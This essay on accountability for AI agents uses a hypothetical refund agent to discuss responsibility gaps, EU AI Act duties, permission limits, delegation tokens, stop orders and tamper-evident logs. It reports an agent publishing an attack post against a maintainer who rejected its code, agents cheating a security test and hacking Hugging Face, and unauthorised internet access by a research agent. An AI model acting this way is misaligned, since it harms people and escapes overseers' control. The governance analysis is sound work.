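The best-known difficulty in deciding who answers for a system is the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a system, the person whose action set off a failure may not have made the decision behind it. Nissenbaum found the problem at several levels: no one in a company is responsible for every development decision, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and the hardware may be at fault instead of the code. Machine learning adds people who frame the task, choose the data and select one trained model from many. It also adds ready-made models, which many people built.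 Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing a harm through these contributions as a technical problem that people can solve.

Sharing responsibility among several companies can also weaken prevention. Suppose the model company, the software firm and the retailer each test for mistakes about faulty goods, and each test has an 80% chance of catching one. If the tests are independent, a mistake has a 0.8% chance of getting past all three (0.2 cubed). If each company skips its test because it assumes the others have tested, every mistake gets through.

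"Bugs" are a barrier to accountability because everyone expects software to have some, which gives developers an excuse when it fails. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, since even a good model makes errors, and one that makes none has probably memorised its training data. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its developers can say they expected it to miss some tumours, and if accuracy falls after launch, they can call that a bug.

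People can also blame the computer. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting for a death it helped cause but did not intend. The engineers of the cancer detector may say that it performed exactly as promised, although people chose to release it at 94%. A developer might also blame a missed tumour on chance, because changing the order of the training examples can alter how well a detection model works. Cooper and colleagues note that someone can alternate between these excuses. The retailer can tell the customer with the coffee machine that a 1% error rate is within specification, and if she asks why that excuses refusing her, it can call the refusal a bug.

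The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Companies claim strong property rights in their software but disclaim responsibility for what it does, usually in terms that users accept with a click. They may also cite trade secrets to keep out independent auditors, or blame the human user, as has happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

Cooper and colleagues think that all four barriers can be weakened, and they find work on fairness encouraging. Many computer scientists developed training methods to reduce discrimination by their models, when they could have dismissed it as an unavoidable bug. Professional expectations can evidently change what counts as an excuse. Cooper and colleagues also want lasting institutions that can call people to account, because a better training method doesn't make anyone answer to a person the model has wronged.

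### The responsibility gap

Nissenbaum worried about people who are to blame and don't come forward. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that with machines that learn, there may be nobody to blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the owner is responsible. If it explodes, the manufacturer is.
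3. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to its surroundings, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

In one of his examples, lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lifts had changed their own settings since installation. Because they learn by trial and error, they cannot work without making occasional errors.

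The refund agent fits this argument only partly. Its model stays the same between updates, so the software firm can test the model that customers will use. The agent is still hard to predict, because customers can write anything and nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by reading its numbers. Matthias also discusses this second difficulty.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias identified one of four gaps. In his, which they call the culpability gap, something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A moral accountability gap opens when people can't explain their own decisions to one another, as when a doctor who used AI to make a diagnosis can't tell the patient the reasons for it. A public accountability gap opens when discretion over official decisions moves from case workers, whom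 citizens could meet, to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors. An active responsibility gap opens when engineers or managers do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the training or motivation to do it.

The retailer can narrow some of these gaps through ordinary management, without settling questions of blame. It can make sure its complaints staff can explain a refusal, and it can make preventing wrongful refusals part of someone's job.

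### Is the gap real, and does it matter?

Several philosophers deny that machines create a culpability gap. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that holding others responsible is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technologies. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) focuses on emotions such as resentment. Anger at a car for breaking down is misplaced, and the paper argues that a similarly detached attitude is appropriate towards AI systems. It concludes that these systems do not undermine the way people ascribe responsibility.

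Others ask why a responsibility gap would be so bad. Peter Königs argued in 2022 that those who worry about responsibility gaps have not made clear when these gaps occur or why they matter. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues both that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap need not be a problem.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses although everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if the technology reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that the comparison assumes someone can set standards of care for AI like those engineers have established for bridges, which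 is still in dispute.

Some worry that gaps in accountability would leave victims uncompensated and give designers less reason to be careful. Strict liability can address both problems, but it would not give victims an explanation.

Matthias's argument is weakest when a firm knew its system was unpredictable and chose to use it. He recognises this difficulty in a footnote, where he allows that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. But he calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. In another footnote, he considers the statistic that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, but sets it aside because it does not guarantee that a given lift will make no error.

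That standard is too strict. A brewery that knows one bottle in ten thousand will burst answers for selling the bottles, even though it can't tell which one will burst. Likewise, the retailer's risk owner could not have known which customers the agent would wrongly refuse, but she had accepted an error rate of 1%. She could also have left refunds to staff, who had decided them before the retailer introduced the agent.

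Her knowledge makes her answerable, but it does not show that she did wrong. If the staff used to refuse 2% of requests wrongly, the agent has halved the errors, and she may have good reason to use it, although the customer should still get her €120. If the staff wrongly refused only 0.5%, she has doubled the errors to save wages, and her decision is much harder to defend.

A smaller gap remains. Suppose that, after competent testing, someone uses a previously unknown trick to get the agent to reveal customers' addresses. The risk owner never accepted that specific risk, but she knew that a system that handles free text can fail in unexpected ways. How much this general knowledge should count against her depends on the standards of care that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci find missing.

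### Arrangements in which nobody can answer

*No One to Blame*, by Nguyen and colleagues, makes a broader claim than Matthias does. It argues that in some arrangements of people, systems and institutions, no amount of effort will produce accountability unless the arrangement changes.

Researchers searched a database of academic papers in March 2026, narrowed 472 results to 14, followed up citations and ended with 15 papers for close analysis. They also reanalysed interviews from an earlier project with 27 AI professionals, 13 with a technical perspective, 7 with a legal one and 7 with a mixed social and technical one. From this material they drew 20 conditions that undermine accountability and turned each into a diagnostic question. The questions include whether a specific person in the organisation is accountable for harm and whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene.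 The interviews also revealed a condition missing from all 15 papers, that people who build or operate AI may not know about the standards they are supposed to meet.

Nguyen and colleagues applied the questions to OpenClaw, using three public sources, and detected 17 of the 20 conditions. OpenClaw has hundreds of contributors and no designated owner, its licence disclaims all liability, and there is no central way to turn off every copy. The researchers found no evidence of the other three conditions: undue deference to the machine, claims that it was too complex to govern, and commercial pressure.

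One of the three sources concerned the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Willison (2026) records that the agent had proposed a minor performance improvement and that Shambaugh had closed the request. The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Nguyen and colleagues stress that the agent was the only party anyone could see.

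They write that the operator could not be identified for over a week. Shambaugh later wrote in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the operator came forward after six days, but anonymously. The operator called the project a social experiment, said that supervision had consisted of five-to-ten-word replies, and had often told the agent to respond to comments without asking. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

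In all of these versions, the operator set the agent up, told it to answer people unsupervised, saw the reaction and left it running. The operator should have explained these decisions, and could have, but was anonymous. The case therefore shows how easily an operator can avoid answering for an agent.

The general claim is also partly true by definition, because if some effort did make a person accountable, Nguyen and colleagues would presumably say that the arrangement had changed. Their appendix is more informative, because it grades the 20 conditions by how hard they are to remove. Only three are entirely conceptually impossible to remove, and all three concern the machine's own incapacities, such as being unable to feel remorse. These three are obstacles only for someone who wants the machine to answer. A fourth, unclear or missing regulation, is partly in the same category. Existing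 measures can deal with several others, including the lack of a responsible person and the lack of authority to intervene. Most of the rest need new rules, contracts or incentives, which are possible, though powerful companies may resist them.

The figure of 17 out of 20 should not be read as a score, because a refund agent in a well-run company would fail the same three questions about the machine. The questions about people are more useful, and a company can ask them before anything goes wrong.

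### Control, benefit and the cheapest precaution

Legislators and companies can decide who answers before an incident occurs. One way is to allocate responsibility by control, as Matthias does at the outset. The software firm would answer for the default instructions, the contractor for the connection to the order records, and the retailer for the €1,000 ceiling. This is fair to the companies but hard on the customer, who would have to find out whose decision caused her refusal. It can also reward a firm for controlling as little as possible.

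Another way is to divide the cost of mistakes in proportion to benefit. Suppose the refund agent saves the retailer €15,000 a month in wages. The retailer pays the software firm €3,000 of this, and the software firm pays the model company €500. Before other costs, the retailer gains €12,000, the software firm €2,500 and the model company €500. If dealing with a month's wrongful refusals costs €6,000 on top of the refunds, they would pay €4,800, €1,000 and €200 respectively. The retailer would pay 80% even if the software firm had written the faulty instructions and was the only one that could edit them.

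It may be better to put the burden on whoever can prevent the harm at the least cost. Cooper and colleagues similarly recommend strict liability for those best placed to prevent a harm, so that victims do not bear the bad luck. Suppose the software firm supplies the same faulty instructions to 50 retailers. It can correct and retest them for €10,000. If each retailer had to find the mistake and work around it for €2,000, they would spend €100,000 between them. The software firm should therefore bear the cost. If the mistake is in a returns policy that the retailer wrote, the retailer can correct it more cheaply.

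The customer can't tell which of these is true, so she still needs to be able to go to the retailer, whatever the companies have agreed among themselves. Who must ultimately pay under the law is a separate question.

A group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center sorts AI systems instead of the parties, according to how dangerous each system is and whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for it. Farrar reports that Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain took the idea from medieval English law on animals.

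| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | "Pomeranian", such as the MyCity chatbot: the owner corrects mistakes and compensates people | "Fox", such as an open-source model that thousands have modified: largely tolerated, unless its creator was malicious or extremely careless |
| High risk | "Pit bull", such as a system that ranks emergency patients: closer regulation, with an owner who is liable | "Wolf", such as agents that earn money and create further agents: regulators may find nobody to hold accountable |

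The scheme quickly shows where an owner is missing and how urgently one is needed. It does little to divide responsibility between an owner and the companies that supplied the system. It would class the refund agent as a Pomeranian because no single refusal does much damage, but together the agent's wrongful refusals deny customers €12,000 a month.

It also risks confusing a system that nobody controls with one that nobody owns. Farrar's nearest real example of a wolf is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents had escaped their creators' control, but they still had a known owner. Medieval villagers would presumably have gone to the owner of an escaped dog before hunting it as a wolf.

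### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties mainly by control. The provider of a high-risk system has to prepare technical documentation, build in record-keeping, make the system accurate and secure, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people with the authority to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and tell the provider about serious problems. Constantino argues that oversight requires both parties. A provider can supply a way to override the system, but the override does no good if the deployer's staff never question the output.

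A company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. The retailer might do the last of these without noticing. If it began using the refund agent to assess which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, that would probably be a use the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III, and the retailer could no longer treat the software firm as the only provider.

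The timetable changed in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated that October, gives these dates:

| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Further prohibitions, added in 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring |
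| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers |

The Annex III rules were originally due in August 2026, and some papers from 2026 wrongly describe them as in force. They were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. The first of these standards, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

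### Names inside the company

A duty on "the provider" or "the deployer" does not identify the person who has to explain a decision. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tries to do so for the companies behind the most capable models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the relevant commitment, which requires these companies to assign four responsibilities:

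- **Oversight** means supervising how the company manages risk, typically through a committee of the board.
- **Ownership** means managing the risk itself and the response to serious incidents. It falls to executives who run the business.
- **Support and monitoring** means helping the owners and checking on them. The code envisages an executive such as a chief risk officer, who is not also in charge of developing the product.
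- **Assurance** means telling the board, independently of the others, whether the arrangements are adequate. Internal auditors often do this.

Because of this separation, the person who gains from a launch is not the only judge of its risks. The code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code doesn't apply to the retailer, which has no such model, but the retailer can divide the work in the same way.

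British financial regulation goes further by holding named individuals responsible. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of his or her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can act against the manager if they show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's disastrous move to a new computer system in 2018. A supplier had run much of the project, and the regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure the bank supervised that supplier adequately. A manager who buys an AI agent from another company is in a similar position.

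For the refund agent, the retailer could fill in the five questions like this:

| What needs an answer | Who answers | To whom | Evidence | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal that a customer disputes | The retailer, through its complaints manager | The customer, then a court or regulator | Her message, the order record and the log | A refund and a corrected decision |
| Accepting a 1% rate of wrongful refusals | The head of customer service, as risk owner | The board | Error estimates and the alternatives she considered | Suspension of the agent, or loss of her authority over it |
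| The €1,000 ceiling | The finance manager who set it | The board | Past claims and losses from fraud | A lower ceiling |
| The default instructions on faulty goods | The software firm's product manager | The risk owner | Earlier versions and test results | Correction at the firm's expense, or loss of the contract |
| Missing or wrong order data | The contractor's project manager | The retailer's head of IT | Tests of the connection | Unpaid repair work |
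| A change to the underlying model | The model company's account manager | The software firm | Advance notice and new test results | A return to the earlier version |
| Monthly checks on a sample of decisions | A risk manager outside customer service | The risk owner and the board | The sample and the errors in it | More checks, or a different person to run them |
| Whether all these arrangements work | The head of internal audit | The board's audit committee | An independent review | A deadline for repairs |

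A real company would put the names of a person and a deputy next to each job title. The retailer would have to include the table's duties in its contracts with the three suppliers, because it can't discipline another company's staff.

Naming a risk owner achieves little if that person can't act on the risk, a problem that Nguyen and colleagues call nominal responsibility. Suppose the head of customer service discovers that wrongful refusals have risen to 3%, but she needs the sales director's permission to switch the agent off. The sales director then decides whether the risk is acceptable, so he should be the named risk owner instead of her.

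## Limiting what the machine may do

A risk owner who can switch the agent off still needs a way to tell when it has gone too far. Suppose the refund agent promises a customer a €200 voucher to make up for a late delivery. If the retailer told it to handle refunds and nothing else, it has exceeded its mandate (the stated limits on what it may do), and someone has to explain how it was able to. If the retailer told it only to keep customers happy, the voucher may have been a waste of money, but the agent broke no rule. Whoever wrote such a loose instruction then has to explain why.

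US government guidance on incidents relies on stated limits in the same way. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the national standards institute (NIST) and two security agencies (NSA and CISA), covers the training and testing of highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise limits its operator set to define the task or ensure human oversight. The limits may be implicit, which is practical in an emergency but can lead to disputes afterwards about what everyone had understood. An action does not qualify if an attacker told the agent to take it, so if a customer tricked the refund agent into paying her twice, the loss would not count as a control incident.

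The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes the range of actions an agent can take from its autonomy, which is its freedom to decide when and how to take them. A mandate has to specify both. The refund agent, for example, can take very few actions, but it can issue refunds of up to €1,000 on its own.

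### Seven ordinary limits

| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs | Who sets it | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | Unrelated work, such as promising vouchers | Staff must deal with odd requests | Head of customer service | Actions of a kind nobody asked for |
| Access rights | Use of records the task does not need | The agent may lack a fact that decides a case | Head of IT | Reads or changes outside the order records |
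| Spending caps | Large losses, from one payment or many | Valid claims wait once the money runs out | Finance manager | A total above the cap |
| Approval | Serious or irreversible actions that nobody has looked at | Staff time and delay | Risk owner | Payments over €1,000 with no approval on file |
| Identifier | Actions that nobody can trace to a responsible party | Registration and upkeep | Head of IT | Two agents sharing one account |
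| Expiry and revocation | Authority that outlasts the job | Interruptions if someone renews it late | Risk owner | Payments by an agent the retailer had retired |
| Order to stop | Further harm once someone notices a fault | Customers wait while staff take over | Risk owner | Actions after the order |

Limits on an agent's tasks are harder to enforce than limits on its resources, meaning the files, tools and services it can use. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. Ordinary software can make a folder read-only, but it can't tell whether an agent is treating customers fairly, and a language model may interpret a fairness rule differently from one case to the next. South and colleagues conclude that plain-language limits are not reliable enough on their own. They propose having a language model turn an instruction such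 as "use the project's folders but not the financial ones" into formal access rules, which a person then checks and corrects.

They therefore treat access rights as the foundation, because an agent can't use tools or data it can't reach, even if someone deceives it. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. For example, a coding assistant that already has the latest documentation may not need to search the web. The refund agent has to read orders and return money to the card used for the purchase, but it doesn't need to change anyone's bank details. Too little access also causes mistakes. Without the repair records, the agent can't see that forty other people have reported the same fault in the same coffee machine.

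A spending cap should also be enforced outside the model. In South and colleagues' example of an agent that books a holiday, the user could give it her card details and tell it to keep to a budget, but whether it did would then depend on the agent's reliability. They prefer booking services that store the card securely and can enforce the limit themselves. The retailer needs one limit on each refund and another on the day's total, say €50,000, because hundreds of ordinary-looking refunds can cost more than a single absurdly large one.

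IMDA suggests requiring human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions and after unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Its examples of irreversible actions include making payments, so following the suggestion literally would send nearly all of the retailer's 333 daily requests to a person, leaving little point in having the agent. The obvious compromise is to require approval only above a threshold, such as €1,000. South and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start granting them without a proper review, so lowering the threshold may not be safer.

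An identifier makes an agent what Leibo and colleagues call "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and attach consequences to what it does. IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, which an organisation may need to tie to a supervising agent, a user or a department. It seems best to tie the refund agent's identity to a department and list the current risk owner's name beside it, because she may change jobs before the retailer replaces the software.

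An agent's authority should also expire. OAuth 2.0, a protocol that can let a calendar service read someone's airline bookings, for example, had to keep access working while the user was offline. Agents need this too, but it also lets a forgotten agent keep acting for months. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that providers update models and deployers alter instructions after release, so the system that a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. The retailer could make the agent's authority expire every three months and whenever the software firm changes the model. Someone would have to track the dates, because a missed renewal would halt refunds.

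### Proof that an agent acts for someone

A limit that only the retailer knows about is of no use to the payment company that deals with its agent. Authenticated delegation is meant to solve this problem. South and colleagues define it as giving an AI system a task in such a way that third parties can verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for what it is doing. For the refund agent it might work like this:

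1. The head of customer service logs in to an identity service, which issues a token, a signed digital record of who she is.
2. She registers the agent, which gets a token of its own. This can describe what the agent is able to do and where it falls short.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It authorises refunds of up to €1,000 each until 31 March, and gives an address where anyone can check whether she has withdrawn it.
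4. The payment company verifies all this before it moves any money, and rejects a request for €1,500.

IMDA adds a rule of thumb that users should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than they have. If a complaints clerk may refund at most €200, an agent she sets up should not be able to refund more.

According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), AI agents often impersonate their users, for instance by operating a web browser as the user would, and outside services can't detect that an agent is involved. A token that names both the user and the agent makes it possible to distinguish the user's actions from the agent's.

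A service may also need to know what an agent can't do. South and colleagues imagine a physician's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal gives it access to every patient record, including a specialist's video assessment, which the agent can't process because it handles only text. The agent produces a diagnosis from the text alone, with a standard caveat that the physician overlooks. If the agent's token had included this limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

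Valid tokens don't show whether an agent made the right decision. The refusal over the coffee machine would have passed every token check, because the agent was authorised and working within its limits for a real retailer. The retailer needs its logs to find out whether the refusal was correct.

### When one agent passes work to another

The refund agent might send photographs of damaged goods to a second agent for assessment and have a third make the payment. IMDA warns that authentication systems typically assume a single individual, and have difficulty when agents start sub-agents or act for several people with different permissions. The request may show the payment agent only that it came from another program. Unless the tokens record the whole chain of delegation, the connection to the head of customer service is lost. Each agent should receive no more authority than the one before it,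 and the agent that assesses photographs doesn't need authority to make payments. Withdrawing the refund agent's authority must also withdraw theirs, or the payment agent may keep working through its queue.

Agents from different organisations also have to check each other. In an example from South and colleagues, a hospital's agent submits a claim to an insurer's agent, and an impostor could submit false claims in the hospital's name.

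Spending caps are easy to get wrong when several agents can spend money. If the refund agent starts five helpers and each receives its own copy of the €50,000 daily cap, they can pay out €250,000 between them. One shared cap is better but can still fail. If two agents check the balance at the same moment when €500 remains for the day, each may pay out €500, which exceeds the cap. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that reserves the money against both the per-payment and overall limits before issuing a single-use credential.

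Errors can pass from one agent to the next even when every agent keeps to its permissions. In IMDA's supply-chain example, one agent makes up a stock figure and the others order too much or too little because of it. Access rights would not prevent this, since those agents are meant to order stock.

### Standards for agent identity

*Provable Authority* describes three protocols for agents that make purchases. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's authorisation as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, and returns a receipt. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, standardises how agents check out. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants. The refund agent works for the retailer, so the retailer would mainly encounter these protocols when a customer's shopping agent placed an order or requested a refund.

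The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has made more progress on tokens in general than on agents. In September it finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). They cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, as Jadhav (2026) explains in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. NIST has also been publishing a series of blog posts on agents. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) opened the series in August with the case for a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in late October. The tenets are not binding, but they may indicate where a standard is heading.

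Singapore's framework is more immediately useful to a company like the retailer. IMDA launched it in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May. According to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026), version 1.5 incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies and adds case studies involving Google, Tencent and others. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the case studies show how organisations have dealt with multi-agent systems, third-party agents and people's tendency to trust automation too much. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

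The January version acknowledged that identity systems usually grant fixed permissions, whereas an agent in a complex setting may need permissions that change with the task and the risk. The refund agent's job is narrow enough that fixed permissions suffice.

### The exposure sum

Once the limits exist, the retailer can work out the most it could lose before the agent handles a single request. For overpayments, the sum is:

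worst loss = requests per hour × limit per request × hours until someone stops the agent

At 10,000 requests a month, about 14 arrive every hour. If the agent paid the full €1,000 on each and nobody stopped it for 24 hours, it would pay out about €333,000. A daily cap of €50,000 would leave room for normal refunds, which come to about €40,000 a day, and would limit the maximum payout over that period to €50,000, some of which the retailer would have owed anyway.

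| Limit per request | Time until it stops | Daily cap | Most it can pay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 24 hours | None | €333,000 |
| €300 | 24 hours | None | €100,000 |
| €1,000 | 1 hour | None | €14,000 |
| €1,000 | 24 hours | €50,000 | €50,000 |

The first three rows are based on the usual rate of requests, which might change. If people learned that the agent was paying everybody and 100 requests came in every hour, a day would cost €2.4 million without a cap but still €50,000 with it.

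How much a faulty agent can pay out depends on when the cap resets. Suppose the €50,000 cap resets at midnight and the fault begins at six in the evening, after €30,000 of normal refunds. The agent can pay another €20,000 that night and €50,000 the next day, a total of €70,000 within 24 hours. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period, instead of to calendar days, prevents this.

A cap makes some customers wait. If €70,000 of valid claims arrive on one day after Christmas, the last €20,000 must be delayed, which affects about 167 people at the average claim of €120. The finance manager could raise the cap for January, provided she records the decision and someone lowers the cap afterwards.

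A spending cap also does not prevent wrongful refusals. An agent that refused everybody for a day would withhold about €40,000 from 333 customers without spending any of its allowance. The retailer needs a separate limit on refusals, such as an automatic pause when they rise well above their usual rate. Even this pause would miss the 1% of requests that the agent wrongly refuses every month, because they are part of the usual rate.

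### The order to stop

How long a faulty agent keeps running depends on how quickly someone decides to stop it and how quickly the order takes effect. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk*, its 18 November 2026 statement on how it contains models from training to release, that it can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI's *Control Room* introduces a central system that tracks every research job that draws on a model. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how the system stops a job. A monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly between checks, a delay OpenAI is trying to eliminate.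 If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses requests until the service returns. OpenAI's public services have separate shutdown arrangements.

At the refund agent's worst rate, a 35-second shutdown would cost about €135 and each hour before anyone gives the order would cost €14,000, so deciding faster would save far more than shutting down faster. In September an OpenAI monitor detected a research agent's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That was far longer than the 30 minutes allowed by a rule OpenAI had announced in August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that a job halts if staff can't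 confirm within that time that an alert is false.

The retailer could adopt the same rule. Enforcing it would limit the loss after an alert to about €7,000, but some false alarms would interrupt refunds. Monitoring also costs money. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) gives a figure for a company that monitors its models closely.

A stop order cannot undo what has already happened, such as a payment or the leak of an address. Since Control Room works by refusing further model output, it would not by itself halt an ordinary program that an agent had already started, or withdraw a request the agent had sent to another company. The retailer can ask customers to return overpayments, but some will have spent the money. Its staff will also have 14 new requests an hour to handle, so the risk owner needs to know in advance who will take them. The agent's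 earlier refusals will stand until somebody reopens those customers' cases.

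## Keeping records and checking the machine's explanations

Before the retailer's staff can reopen a case, they have to find out what information the agent had and what it did. A customer database usually holds only the outcome, such as "refund refused, 10 March". A good log would let someone who has never seen the system, such as an ombudsman's caseworker, work out how the agent reached that decision.

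### What a record has to contain

For each decision, the log should record the model and its version, the instructions in effect, the request, each tool the agent used and what it returned, the action the agent took, any approval by a person, and the time of each step.

The log should identify the exact version of the model as well as its name, because the model company may update the model without renaming it. It should include both the software firm's default instructions and the retailer's additions, since either company may edit its part without telling the other. It should also record the data a tool returned, as well as the fact that the agent used the tool. If the order database gave the wrong purchase date and somebody later corrected it, an investigator who looks only at the corrected record will blame the agent for a clerical error.

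With all this, an outsider can run the request again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single rerun may differ from the original. Repeating the request a hundred times and counting the refusals is better. That requires the model company to keep the old version available, which the retailer may have to negotiate in advance.

Other records date from before the decision. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends identifying each dataset and training run, so that someone can trace a fault to the data that produced it. The retailer will not have these records, which belong to the model company and perhaps the software firm.

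Even a complete technical log may leave out what the people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do what, which a list of inputs, outputs and tool calls will not show. It proposes also recording when authority passes between person and machine, when someone exercises oversight, how they try to repair a misunderstanding, and who was responsible for the final decision. One of its test cases is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian dispute over wrong advice from an airline's chatbot. At the retailer, a complaints clerk might click "confirm" on a refusal. An ordinary log would show the click, but not whether the clerk was supposed to review the decision or only pass it on.

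### A flight recorder for robots

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They chose the word "ethical" because they think it is irresponsible to deploy a social robot, one that interacts with people, without such a recorder.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a draft standard. The recorder holds one record about the robot, one about the stored data, and a long series of records of what the robot sensed and did. The record about the robot must include the name and contact details of a responsible person, but the operator's name is optional. The operational records have fields for motor commands, sensor readings, camera images, sound, text, and the robot's decisions and the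 reasons for them. Nearly all of these fields are optional, including those for decisions and reasons, so a robot could comply without recording what an investigator would most want to know.

Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording can't affect how the robot behaves. Winfield and colleagues also want robots to answer when a user asks "Why did you just do that?", but they note that a robot would have to read its own recorder to do so, which would break the one-way rule. The rule has another advantage for the refund agent, because if a separate program records every tool call as it passes through, the agent can't leave a call out of the log or delete it afterwards.

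When a recorder is full, it overwrites its oldest entries. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. That is enough for a crash, which people notice at once, but a customer may take months to complain about a refund, and by then the record of it could be gone.

The proposal also seems to suit some machines better than others. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) discusses robots with an "ethical governor", a component that checks their choices. According to the paper, a recording of the governor's internal states would show an investigator exactly why a robot chose wrongly. This is plausible if the governor applies rules that a person can read. A language model's internal states are long lists of numbers, and recording them all would not by itself explain the model's choice.

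### Showing that nobody has changed the log

A log is weak evidence if the company under suspicion could have edited it. The draft standard for robots gives each record a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents. The checksum is non-cryptographic, so it will catch accidental damage but not a deliberate change by someone who also recalculates the code.

TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12*, a page from a seller of logging software, lists stronger methods, including hash chains. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a different text with the same one. A hash chain works like this:

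1. The logging program calculates the fingerprint of entry 1 and copies it into entry 2.
2. It calculates the fingerprint of entry 2, including the copied fingerprint, and puts that into entry 3, and so on.
3. If someone later edits entry 1, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 2. Correcting that copy changes the fingerprint of entry 2, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 3.
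4. To hide the edit, the person has to rewrite every later entry.

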